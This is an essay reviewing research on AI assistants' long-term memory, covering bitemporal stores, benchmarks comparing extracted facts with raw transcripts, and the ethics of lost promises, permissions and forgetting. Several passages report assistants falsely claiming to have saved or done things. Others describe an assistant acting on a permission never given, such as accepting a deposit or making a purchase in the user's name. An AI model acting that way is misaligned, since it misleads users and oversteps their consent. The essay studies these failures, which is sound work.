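*MIRIX-2.0* (2026) describes a memory system in which the original evidence must stay recoverable even after the system merges its notes. *Chronos* (2026) describes a system that keeps one calendar of dated events and another of the raw exchanges.

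A pointer shows where an entry came from, but the entry may still be wrong. Zep, a company that sells a memory service for AI agents, links each stored fact to its source, but its *Context Graph overview* warns that this doesn't guarantee that either is correct. If a model misread Ruth in March, the pointer leads to text that contradicts the entry, but that helps only if someone or something reads it. The pointer is also useless once she deletes the chat.

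### Retiring entries without deleting them

An append-only store adds new records and never overwrites old ones. When Ruth gives her new address in July, the system saves it with a note that it replaces the old one. The system skips the old address when answering questions about the present, but can still retrieve it when she writes to her former landlord.

Systems differ in when they decide which facts are current. According to *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026), APEX-MEM resolves changes when a question arrives, while MemStrata uses fixed rules to replace old facts. Either way, the outdated entry needs to be clearly marked. Poikarayil and colleagues found that old values mislead models, and they recommend also keeping the entry's source and period of validity.

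Keeping every record also preserves the order of events, which can determine whether a promise still applies. Suppose Ruth asks for the reminder in March, cancels it in April, and asks again in May in almost the same words. A system that merges similar entries could treat the May request as a duplicate, leaving the cancellation as the latest instruction. *MIRIX-2.0* prevents this by requiring that separate events stay separate even when their wording is similar. *Stashbird* (2026), another memory system, stores each turn with its author, its content, the time of the message and the time the system took it in.

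### When a fact held and when the system learned it

The date on an entry usually shows when someone said something, which *Time and Space* (2026) distinguishes from the period during which a fact was true. The survey *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) uses two terms from database design. Valid time is when something happened or was true, and transaction time is when the system recorded it. A store that keeps both is called bitemporal.

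The best-known example for assistants is Zep's, which Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025), in *Zep*, describe. The system keeps each message, with its date, as an "episode". A language model then picks out entities, such as people and places, and the facts that connect them. The result is a graph, a network with entities as its points and facts as the lines between them. Each fact can have four dates. Suppose Ruth moves on 20 June but tells the assistant only on 5 July:

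| Fact | True from | True until | Recorded | Retired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth lives in the old flat | 3 March | 20 June | 3 March | 5 July |
| Ruth lives in the new flat | 20 June | – | 5 July | – |

When the second fact arrives, a language model compares it with related facts in the store. If the model finds that the new fact contradicts an old one over the same period, the system sets the old fact's end date to the new fact's start date, which is why 20 June appears in both rows.

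The two dates show both where Ruth lived on a given day and which address the assistant had on record, which a single date would confuse. On 25 June, she lived in the new flat, but the assistant still had the old one on record. If it recommended a dentist near the old flat that day, the dates show that it was relying on what she had told it.

The first date in the table is supposed to show when a fact became true, but it may only repeat the date of the conversation. Ruth may have lived in the old flat for years, but Zep's published instructions tell the model to use the date of the message for any fact in the present tense. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) gives "where did the user live in February?" as a question that these dates make answerable, yet Ruth's record has no address before March. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) also says that valid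 time typically comes from when the system observed or extracted the memory.

The four dates also can't show that a fact is in doubt. Ruth's remark about sorting through her brother's flat doesn't clearly contradict "Ruth's brother is ill", so the illness would probably keep its blank end date and count as current. CUPMEM could mark whether he is still ill as unknown. Zep's instructions do at least tell the model not to infer dates from related events, which should stop it from inventing a date of death.

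Facts that expire without being contradicted cause a similar problem. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) criticises Zep for treating facts as current until something explicitly replaces them. In its tests of Graphiti, Zep's open-source engine, 24% of answers about expired arrangements were out of date. The paper's modified version reduced this to 7%.

### LongMemEval and the first comparisons

These designs preserve more of the record, but that doesn't mean an assistant will answer better with them. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LongMemEval*, built the benchmark that many later studies use to test this. It has 500 questions, each with its own history of simulated chats, and comes in a version of about 115,000 tokens per history and another of about 1.5 million. The questions are of seven types:

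- something the user said in one conversation;
- something the assistant said in one conversation;
- a preference that should shape a reply;
- information spread over several conversations;
- a fact that has since changed;
- dates and the time between events;
- something the user never said, where the right response is to say so.

Users in these chats reveal facts in passing. For example, someone who has bought a car asks for help with insurance without announcing the purchase.

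In August 2024, human testers typed short histories of three to six sessions into ChatGPT and Coze, another commercial assistant that stored facts about users. They then asked each assistant 97 of the questions. ChatGPT answered 58% correctly with GPT-4o and 71% with GPT-4o mini, while Coze answered 33% correctly with GPT-4o. GPT-4o answered 92% correctly when it read the same histories in full. Wu and colleagues found that ChatGPT tended to overwrite important information as the chats went on, and that Coze often failed to record what users mentioned indirectly. Both products were early versions, so the scores are of historical interest only.

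Wu and colleagues also compared storage formats on the long version. Storing single exchanges worked better than storing whole sessions when GPT-4o wrote the answers. Replacing the text with summaries or extracted facts lowered overall scores, although extracted facts helped with questions that drew on several conversations.

The best arrangement stored the original exchanges and indexed each one by its own text together with the facts a model had extracted from it. With ten exchanges retrieved, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 67% to 72%. Indexing by the facts alone gave 66.4%, so the facts seem to work best as an additional way to find the original text.

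### Later comparisons

In a test on the shorter version by Rasmussen and colleagues, who work for Zep, GPT-4o scored 71.2% with Zep and 60.2% when it read the full history. Using Zep also cut the text it had to read from 115,000 tokens to 1,600 and the response time from 28.9 seconds to 2.6. The test compared Zep's extraction only with reading the full history, so it doesn't show whether searching the original text would have done better.

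The one large loss was on questions about what the assistant had said, where accuracy fell from 94.6% to 80.4%. A promise such as "I'll remind you before you sign" falls into this category. Zep had kept the original messages, but the model received only dated facts and summaries of entities. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) reports that Graphiti's search also returns rewritten facts rather than the raw content. In that paper's deliberately difficult tests, Graphiti scored 24% in its best category, while Lethe, a rival store that keeps the raw text, scored between 82% and 100% in most categories. Lethe's developers created the tests, so the size of the gap warrants some caution.

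In 2025, extraction still seemed well ahead of plain search. *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline for Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2025) lists LoCoMo scores with GPT-4o mini of 61.3% and 58.5% for the extraction systems Mem0 and Zep, and 30.2% for a search of the original text.

Two studies suggest the opposite. Tao An (2026), in *Fidelity Before Structure*, kept the search method and the models fixed and changed only what the system stored. One version stored 512-character chunks of transcript, and the other stored facts that GPT-4o mini extracted. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?*, compared six memory systems with a search of the raw history. They used LongMemEval and BEAM, which has 20 conversations with 20 questions each.

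The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The GPT-4o results come from An, and the Qwen3-30B results come from Zhou and colleagues. For Qwen3-30B, it shows only the best system of each kind.

| Benchmark | Answering model | Text allowed per question | Original text | Memory system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | GPT-4o | 15 items, at most 5,000 tokens | 43.9 | 28.0 |
| LongMemEval | GPT-4o | 15 items, at most 5,000 tokens | 67.4 | 45.4 |
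| LongMemEval | Qwen3-30B | Each system's own settings | 78.0 | 64.0 (LightMem) |
| LongMemEval | Qwen3-30B | 1,000 tokens | 73.2 | 69.0 |
| BEAM | Qwen3-30B | Each system's own settings | 56.2 | 53.9 (MemoryBank) |
| BEAM | Qwen3-30B | 1,000 tokens | 57.7 | 54.4 |

The original text scored higher in every comparison, by about 2 to 22 points. MemoryBank scored only slightly lower on BEAM, but it stores original exchanges alongside its summaries, so its score doesn't really measure extraction alone.

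Differences in search quality probably explain much of the disagreement with the 2025 figures. When Zhou and colleagues searched the LongMemEval transcripts with an older embedding model, accuracy was 63.2%, slightly below LightMem. A newer embedding model raised it to 78.0% with the same text and answering model. A score of 30% for raw text may therefore be due more to poor search than to the use of transcripts.

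The larger gaps in An's study could have arisen because chunks are longer than extracted facts, which gave the model more to read. When An retrieved more facts to make up the difference, their score on LoCoMo rose only from 28.0% to 29.2%. He also tried storing original sentences about as short as the facts, and these still scored 5.7 points higher than the facts. An designed the fact-extraction system himself, so he had little reason to make it look bad, though other ways of extracting facts might do better.

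### Where extraction helps and where it hurts

Extracting facts can reduce the money, tokens or time needed for each answer, but often it doesn't. For the 699 LoCoMo questions, An's extracted facts cost $2.33 in total and the chunks $3.84. Because the facts led to fewer correct answers, the cost per thousand correct answers was almost the same, at $11.90 for the facts and $12.50 for the chunks. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, LightMem used 700 tokens and 0.6 seconds per question on LongMemEval, compared with 1,800 tokens and 1.1 seconds for the best raw search. The other five memory systems used more tokens and took longer than that search. To build its memory, LightMem first spent 6 minutes processing each history, and A-Mem spent more than three and a half hours.

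Short facts are also easier for a weak model to use. With Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, memory systems beat raw search on LongMemEval at every limit on text length. This advantage shrank with larger models.

The benefit for questions whose evidence is spread over several conversations has been less consistent. On invented conversations in which each planted fact became exactly one entry, An's facts passed 81% of questions that combined several facts, compared with about 25% for chunks. But on the LongMemEval questions that draw on several conversations, chunks scored 62.8% and facts 34.7%. Zhou and colleagues also found that raw text scored higher on these questions, by 5 points.

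Systems that extract facts are better than searches of the original text at recognising when a question has no answer. On BEAM, the best memory system handled 76.2% of unanswerable questions correctly, compared with 61.2% for the best raw search. An also found that chunks of the original text did worse than extracted facts on LoCoMo's unanswerable questions, though both did badly. He explains that searching the original text tends to turn up something related, which the model then gives as the answer.

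Summaries most clearly lose exact wording. An gives the example of a programmer who asks for type hints "everywhere" (type hints are labels that show what kind of data a piece of code handles). A summary records a preference for type hints but drops "everywhere". On planted instructions and facts like this, assistants gave an exact answer 14% of the time when using summaries and 91% when searching transcripts. They reached 93% with extracted facts, because An's system attached a short quotation to each fact.

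The results on time and order are mixed. An's chunks led by 19 points on LoCoMo's questions about time, but Zhou and colleagues found a difference of less than a point between the best systems on LongMemEval's questions about time. On questions about the order of events, the best memory system led by one point, 37% to 36%. None of these studies scores conditions separately, though conditions are probably at similar risk to "everywhere".

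### What a transcript cannot supply

Even a complete transcript contains only what was said in the chat. Ruth might sign the lease in the landlord's office, or get her deposit back, without telling the assistant. The transcript would then show the assistant's promise to remind her but not how the matter ended. It also wouldn't show what she meant by an ambiguous remark.

Models misread transcripts too. When Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the conversations that contained the answer, it answered 87% of the questions correctly. Telling it to take notes on each conversation first raised this to 92%. Current models may well do better, and neither 2026 study tested one of the strongest. But a model can still miss a condition, such as an "unless", in the text it is given.

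Keeping the original words also doesn't ensure that a search will find them. When Zhou and colleagues bypassed the search on BEAM and supplied the relevant passages directly, MemoryBank and A-Mem did almost as well as the original text. With ordinary searches, their best scores were 21 to 22 points lower, and the original text's score fell by a similar amount. The search method that did best on average indexed only the users' messages, so it would have left out every promise an assistant made.

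### The case for forgetting

All of this assumes that a fuller record is better for the user. In *Delete* (2009), Viktor Mayer-Schönberger argues that for most of history people forgot by default and remembered only with effort, and that cheap digital storage has reversed this. He thinks this threatens both freedom, because people who expect a permanent record become careful about what they say, and judgement, because old details come back with more weight than they deserve. In one of his examples, a woman looking through her old emails to a friend finds a bitter episode she had forgotten, and it spoils her feelings about him now.

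The same can happen with an assistant. Suppose a user said in 2024 that she was drinking too much, and she stopped the following year. Because it is dated, the entry "In 2024, user said she was drinking too much" will always be accurate, but she may want to leave that year behind and not have a model read the entry in 2027 when she asks for help planning a party.

Privacy is another reason not to keep full transcripts. A transcript contains everything the user said before asking her question, including details about people who never agreed to appear in it. If someone gets into her account, full transcripts would reveal far more than three short entries.

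Mayer-Schönberger proposes that people set an expiry date when they store information. This works well for a birthday party or a hotel booking, but less well when the user can't tell how long something will matter. If Ruth set her request about the deposit to expire on 30 June and the signing slipped to July, the reminder would disappear just before she needed it. Tying the expiry to the signing would be safer, but the system would then have to detect that she had signed.

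Keeping retired entries can also make it harder to erase a memory. In the graph-native bitemporal store, deleting a memory closes its date ranges but leaves the data in storage. This is useful for looking back, but it would not satisfy a user exercising the right to erasure. Wu and colleagues warned in 2024 that memory without a way to delete could make a system less trustworthy.

Retiring and deleting therefore need to be separate operations. The system can retire Ruth's old address when she moves, and delete something she told it in confidence when she asks. Pointers make deletion easier, because a system that records which entries came from a turn can delete them along with it. *Stashbird* combines such links with selective deletion. Deleting one chat's content from a summary of forty chats is harder, because the summary has to be rewritten.

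### Keeping exact words only for promises and requests

A possible compromise is to keep exact words only for commitments and explicit requests, and to shorten everything else to ordinary entries or delete it. From Ruth's March chat, the system would keep her two requests, the assistant's replies to them, and the date. That might be 60 words out of 2,100, including both conditions.

But a model first has to recognise what to keep. An's system is a fair test of a similar idea, because it labels items by type, including decisions, to-dos and reminders, and attaches a quotation from the source. It did very well when each planted fact was a single clear statement. In LoCoMo's more natural conversations, An examined 58 questions that were answered correctly from the chunks but incorrectly from the extracted facts. In 29% of them, the fact was missing from every entry. Few of these questions are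 likely to involve promises, so the figure doesn't estimate how many promises a system would miss, but it shows how much harder it is to recognise what to keep in ordinary talk.

People often make commitments without using the obvious words. Ruth might say, "I always forget about deposits," and the assistant might reply, "I'll keep an eye on that." She hasn't explicitly asked for anything, but she could reasonably rely on the reply. A rule that looks for phrases such as "remind me" or "I promise" would miss this exchange, while one that catches every polite offer of help would keep too much of the conversation.

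Small error rates also add up. Ruth's March chat contains two requests and two acceptances that a model would need to recognise. If it caught each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would catch all four only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). If the assistant's next reply were kept automatically after each detected request, the model would need to recognise only the two requests, which would raise the figure to 81% (0.9²).

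Keeping doubtful cases makes sense because an unnecessary quotation takes up little space, while a promise the assistant fails to save may be lost for good if Ruth later deletes the chat. But keeping them reduces privacy, because requests often contain what a user wants to protect. Ruth's words about not mentioning her brother reveal that there is something about him she would rather not discuss. The assistant could ask her at the time whether to keep those words, but only if it recognised the request.

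## How errors in the record affect promises, requests and care

If the assistant doesn't recognise a request when Ruth makes it, she may not find out for months. The table traces four errors from the conversation to their effects. In the last row, suppose her brother recovered over the summer.

| Error | What happened | What the memory contains | What the assistant does | How Ruth might find out |
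|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten undertaking | In March, it agreed to remind her about the deposit before she signed | "User is signing a lease in June." | In June, it gives her directions to the landlord's office and doesn't mention the deposit | When she loses the money, if she remembers asking |
| Lost request for silence | In March, she asked it not to mention her brother unless she did | "User has a brother who is ill." | In April, it recommends refundable tickets because of his health | At once |
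| Permission never given | In April, it offered to answer her landlord's emails, and she asked about removal vans instead | "User wants assistant to answer her landlord's emails." | In May, it accepts a larger deposit in her name | When the landlord mentions it, or if she reads her sent mail |
| Outdated state | In August, she mentioned that her brother was running again | "User's brother is ill." | In September, it hopes his treatment is going well | At once, unless the entry affects only its tone or advice |

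### The forgotten reminder

If Ruth has a claim to the reminder, the missing entry doesn't cancel it, just as the false tick on Tom's list didn't release him from his promise. The company that runs the assistant also has a weaker excuse than Tom, because it built the system that left the promise out, whereas a colleague spoiled Tom's list.

Ruth may never notice the missed reminder. People ask for reminders so that they can stop thinking about something, and by June she may have forgotten both the deposit and her request. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* describes someone who had forgotten their earlier instructions to a model and asked it to repeat them, but the model no longer had them. If Ruth remembers the deposit herself, she loses nothing and has no reason to ask why the assistant didn't remind her.

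An assistant may break a promise because the product can't act between the user's messages, rather than because of an error in its memory. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) study such promises in *Empty Commitments*. They gave four small open models 293 requests, such as one for a reminder to pay the rent. The models had no tools and no information about their own limits. In 45.9% of the replies, the model promised something it couldn't do or claimed to have done it already.

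The failure rate of GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, was only 4.4%, mostly because it said what it couldn't do. But it also graded every reply in the study, including its own. The grading tended to be too harsh, and Tang and colleagues calculate that the small models' failure rate was at least 31.5%. They wrote about half of the requests from templates. On requests taken from existing collections, the failure rate was lower, about one in four.

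The small models did worst when users asked them to remember something for next time, failing in 82% of replies. Even when the models had a memory tool that worked, in about one reply in ten they said they had saved something when they hadn't used the tool. A user who reads "I've saved that" is unlikely to check whether the entry exists.

### The broken silence

In the second case, Ruth has a complaint even though the entry is accurate, but she can at least object immediately. Objecting doesn't always work. One person Guo and colleagues interviewed described a companion that kept bringing up the details of a painful experience even when the user tried to move on.

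The error is harder to notice when only the condition is lost. If the assistant says nothing about her brother when she brings up his flat in May, she can't tell whether it is respecting her request or has no record of his illness. Between people, this silence can hurt. *Deliberate memory display can enhance conveyed value* cites research by Ray and colleagues, who found that forgetting someone's characteristics or past dealings conveys that these are relatively unimportant.

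### Consent that the user never gave

Permission gives someone a right they would otherwise lack, and here only Ruth can give it. The false entry therefore doesn't give the assistant the right to agree to the larger deposit, and doing so wrongs her even if the amount is reasonable. The landlord may also have a complaint, since he took the email as her answer.

This error can stay hidden for a long time, and asking the assistant about it may not help, because it could cite the entry as her instruction, much as one model justified an audiobook purchase as "per your preference". Accurate memories can also distort what an agent does. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) reports that agents with truthful memories about a user made many more mistakes when choosing tool settings than agents without such memories.

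An assistant may also let the wrong person cancel a promise. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which an assistant shared by a team promised one member to do something later, such as booking a room once the agenda was final, and someone then cancelled. When the assistant had no instructions about who could cancel, and a colleague with no authority over the promise told it directly not to bother, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 83%. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B had the opposite problem, carrying out the promise in 69% of runs after the person who had asked for it cancelled.

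Telling the models whom they had made a promise to reduced the first error but not the second. The second error fell only when the record also showed that this person had released them from the promise. Having the agent keep its own list of commitments eliminated the second error in four of five models. GPT-6 Luna scored 83% with both the list and a paragraph on who may cancel a commitment, compared with 49% with the paragraph alone.

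### Sympathy at the wrong time

Whether the remark about treatment wrongs Ruth depends on what she has told the assistant. A friend who made the same remark would owe her an apology if she had told them in August that her brother had recovered, but not if they hadn't heard. The same goes for a cheerful question about his running if he has since died. The entry doesn't show which situation applies, because it would be the same whether she had never mentioned a change or the system had missed it.

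She would notice either remark, but she might not notice if the assistant made fewer jokes or left her brother out of holiday plans. Some people like unannounced uses of memory. One user whom Guo and colleagues interviewed enjoyed it when a role-play character silently repeated a familiar gesture, putting the user's hand in his pocket. But when the assistant doesn't say what it is relying on, the user can't correct any mistakes.

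Even a recent and accurate memory can be out of place. In the same interviews, one user was happily singing karaoke two days after a low mood when her companion asked, "are you okay?" Another user said she wanted an iced drink, and the companion reminded her to avoid cold things.

Guo and colleagues wrote instructions that tell a model to check, among other things, whether a memory is still valid, whether the user permits its use and whether it adds anything now. The model can then ignore the memory, use it silently, mention it or ask the user before using it. Two AI judges, and no people, compared 400 pairs of replies. They preferred the replies written with the instructions by net margins of 15 and 23 percentage points, though the advantage was unclear for the GPT and Claude models.

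### Is there anyone to make the promise?

All four cases depend on the assistant, or someone behind it, being able to owe Ruth something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that promises seem to create obligations immediately, by an act of will. If software has no will, no one has made a promise, and Ruth has no claim to a reminder, just as a weather app's forecast gives her no claim to sunshine.

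Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* quotes Nickel, who calls it "absurd" to hold a computer system accountable for a promise. It also quotes Butlin and Viebahn, who deny that anything can be good or bad for such systems, so losing credibility does not penalize the systems. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) finds strong arguments both for and against the view that chatbots can assert things.

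Even if software can't make promises, that only casts doubt on whether the assistant promised Ruth a reminder. Whether she gave it permission to answer her emails depends on what she did, not on what kind of thing the assistant is. When she asked it to keep quiet about something she had told it, she set a limit on how the company's product should use that information, which the company can respect or ignore. A remark about her brother's health can be careless even if it breaks no promise.

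Another view is that the company is bound, because the chatbot speaks for it much as an order form does. Löhr accepts this for purchases but not for most conversation. In his example, a home assistant promises to buy a product when it comes out, and then doesn't. The manufacturer finds no defect, because the device is still learning and is expected to make mistakes. Löhr argues that the company couldn't predict or control this particular promise, so the customer can't reasonably hold the company to it, and there is nobody else to hold to it. He would rather extend our notion of responsibility to the chatbot than conclude that it never really speaks.

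He seems to excuse the company too easily. It may be unable to predict a particular sentence, but it can find out before launch whether its product can send reminders. Tang and colleagues can detect an impossible promise from one exchange and a description of the product. The company also decides how the product's memory treats commitments. The company may therefore be at fault, but this doesn't show that it made a promise. On Owens's account, a promise requires communicating an intention to bind oneself, and a company could state in its terms that it has no such intention.

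On the remaining view, Ruth's reliance creates the claim. If the assistant's assurance led her to leave the deposit out of her diary, the company encouraged her to count on something and she lost money as a result. This view is the easiest of the three to defend because it doesn't need a promisor, but it gives her a weaker claim than a promise would. If she also put the deposit in her diary, she lost nothing and has no claim. A timely warning would also end the claim, whereas only she could release someone from a promise. Warnings are easy to provide. When Tang and colleagues added a few sentences to the prompt saying what the assistant couldn't do, the small models' failure rate fell from 45.9% to 25.0%.

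### What the tribunal decided in Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, after their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought tickets and applied in time, but the airline refused because its policy excluded applications made after travel.

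In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the airline's own website.

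The tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation rather than for breaking a promise, so it did not consider whether a chatbot can make one. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it had carelessly given inaccurate information, and that reasonable reliance on this information had caused a loss. The law firm McDermott's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) suggests another legal route, apparent authority. Under this doctrine, someone can count as a company's agent if others reasonably infer from the company's conduct that it authorised that person to act.

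The key evidence was Moffatt's own screenshot of the conversation, which included the 90-day rule. The decision mentions no log from Air Canada. After Moffatt emailed the screenshot, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", and the airline doesn't seem to have disputed what the chatbot wrote. A memory entry such as "User asked about bereavement fares" would have proved very little, because it leaves out the rule the chatbot gave.

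The Civil Resolution Tribunal also explained that if a party doesn't provide relevant evidence and has no good reason, the tribunal may assume that the evidence wouldn't have helped that party. It used this principle only to settle the price of the reduced fare. A future tribunal might apply it to a company that could produce a chat log and didn't.

Ruth's case would be harder to win because Air Canada's chatbot misstated an existing policy, while "I'll remind you" is about the future. She could argue that the assistant misled her about what it could do if the product had no way to send reminders, but that argument is weaker if it could send them and lost the entry. The decision is also a limited guide for other courts. In a message to a legal mailing list titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) calls it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis.

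### Friends misremember too

People also reconstruct the past when they remember it. In experiments published in 1932, the psychologist Frederic Bartlett found that people retelling an unfamiliar story changed it to fit their own expectations. Elizabeth Loftus later showed that the wording of a question can alter what witnesses remember. Daniel Schacter argues that such errors are by-products of a generally useful memory system that also helps people imagine the future. Friendships survive these errors, so perhaps people should be equally tolerant of an assistant's mistakes.

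That is reasonable for ordinary lapses, and an assistant that can search its transcripts has better evidence than any friend. But an assistant's user often lacks some protections that friends have.

Ruth and Tom each have their own memory of their lunch, so when one of them gets it wrong, the other may notice. A user also has her own memory, but she may be relying on the assistant for what she has forgotten. Loftus's findings also suggest that a confident false account from the assistant could change what the user remembers. This is an inference from research on witnesses, and the studies of assistants described here have not tested it.

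When Ruth corrects Tom, he can also reconsider whatever he had concluded from his mistake. Models seem bad at this. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) studied how models build profiles of users over several rounds and found that the most capable models almost never revised their earlier inferences.

Tom may also hesitate, or say he thinks it was in March. Stored errors often have no such sign of doubt. In tests of *REMORA*, a voice assistant for people who need help remembering, poor acoustics made the speech recogniser replace words much more often than it omitted them, so the mistakes looked like ordinary sentences.

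The label and date on an entry can help a model judge it, but they can also mislead. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) varied the label, date, source and position of an outdated note. Removing the label made models of every size tested rely on the note more, and giving the note a falsely recent date did the most damage in the largest models. Asking a model how much it has guessed isn't a dependable check either. *The Personalization Mirage* found that the models reporting the fewest unsupported inferences made the most, though each model's reports were moderately informative about its own errors.

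The scale is different too. Tom's bad memory affects the few people who rely on him, and Ruth's other friends will forget different things. If a company's extraction model tends to drop conditions, it may do so for many users at once, but the company can fix the fault for all of them with one update.

Some kinds of memory loss also harm friendships more than others. In *Memory as Social Glue*, Davidson, Drouin and colleagues (2012) studied the close relationships of three people with amnesia. The two who developed it as adults had made few new close friends in the decades since, and an unusually high share of their close relationships were with family. Three patients are too few to establish a general rule, and brain injuries often affect more than memory. But the findings suggest that it is hard to make new friends without remembering your past interactions with them.

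### Harm shown and harm argued

Nobody seems to have measured how users are affected when an assistant loses the record of a promise or records a permission that was never given. The argument that these errors do harm is based on what a user could lose, such as a deposit. The closest evidence is about AI companions and trust in chatbots generally.

Complaints about forgetting go back several years. In *Companion AI and Ethical Design*, Vidler and Middleweek (2026) used keywords to select 14,081 posts and comments about the companion app Replika, written between March 2017 and 1 January 2021, from a Reddit forum. They classed 866 of these (6.1%) as concerning lost progress and counted 417 mentions of "forgot". They conclude that such faults hurt users emotionally, and note that half of the records contained intimate language.

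The counts are weak evidence of that. The records were selected partly for intimate language, so finding a lot of it is unsurprising. Keywords also don't show who forgot what, and the average tone of the records about lost progress was slightly positive.

Users' distress is better documented for Replika's removal of sexual role-play from its app on 3 February 2023. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 3,072 Reddit posts from before the change with 9,721 from after it. Negative posts rose from about 23 to 141 a day, and positive ones from 24 to 60. The negative share rose by about 11 percentage points, whereas it had fallen by about one in the same weeks of 2022. People who post on Reddit are not typical users, but the comparison with 2022 makes it likely that the change caused the reaction.

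In a separate survey, De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 users how much they would mourn various losses. The average was 64 out of 100 for their Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, reports that OpenAI's change from GPT-4 to GPT-5 also caused a backlash, but with less sadness and fewer mentions of completely losing the companion's persona.

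These studies show that people can be deeply upset when a companion changes. They don't show that a memory error has the same effect, because Replika had removed a feature and, according to some users, altered the companions' personalities. De Freitas and colleagues cite research in which people saw changes in someone's morality or personality as more disruptive to that person's identity than changes in memory.

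Studies closer to memory have found smaller effects or none. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025), an agent with access to users' personal details was supposed to flag disclosures that the users considered sensitive. The 56 users whose agent missed at least one rated their trust 0.58 points lower on a seven-point scale than the 92 whose agent caught them all. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. It is still the closest result to the case of Ruth, whose request for silence was lost.

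*Tailored to you* (2026) compared a chatbot with memory against a control over several sessions. The memory made no significant difference to how much people regretted sharing information, or to how appropriate or competent they found the chatbot. The experiment did not test a faulty memory. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) found no significant difference between people's willingness to continue with a chatbot presented as a stranger (4.60) and with one presented as familiar (5.00).

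People differ in how much they want a chatbot to remember. Participants in *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025) noticed that their chatbot remembered earlier conversations inconsistently. One wanted it to keep everything, while another wanted to block some memories and restore them later.

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked users how false statements by chatbots, on any subject, had affected their trust. Trust was unchanged for 49%, slightly lower for 20% and much lower for 31%. Some of the last group hadn't known that chatbots invent things, and probably lost trust only when the survey showed them an example. Ruth will likewise keep trusting her assistant with her landlord's emails until she sees the one about the deposit.
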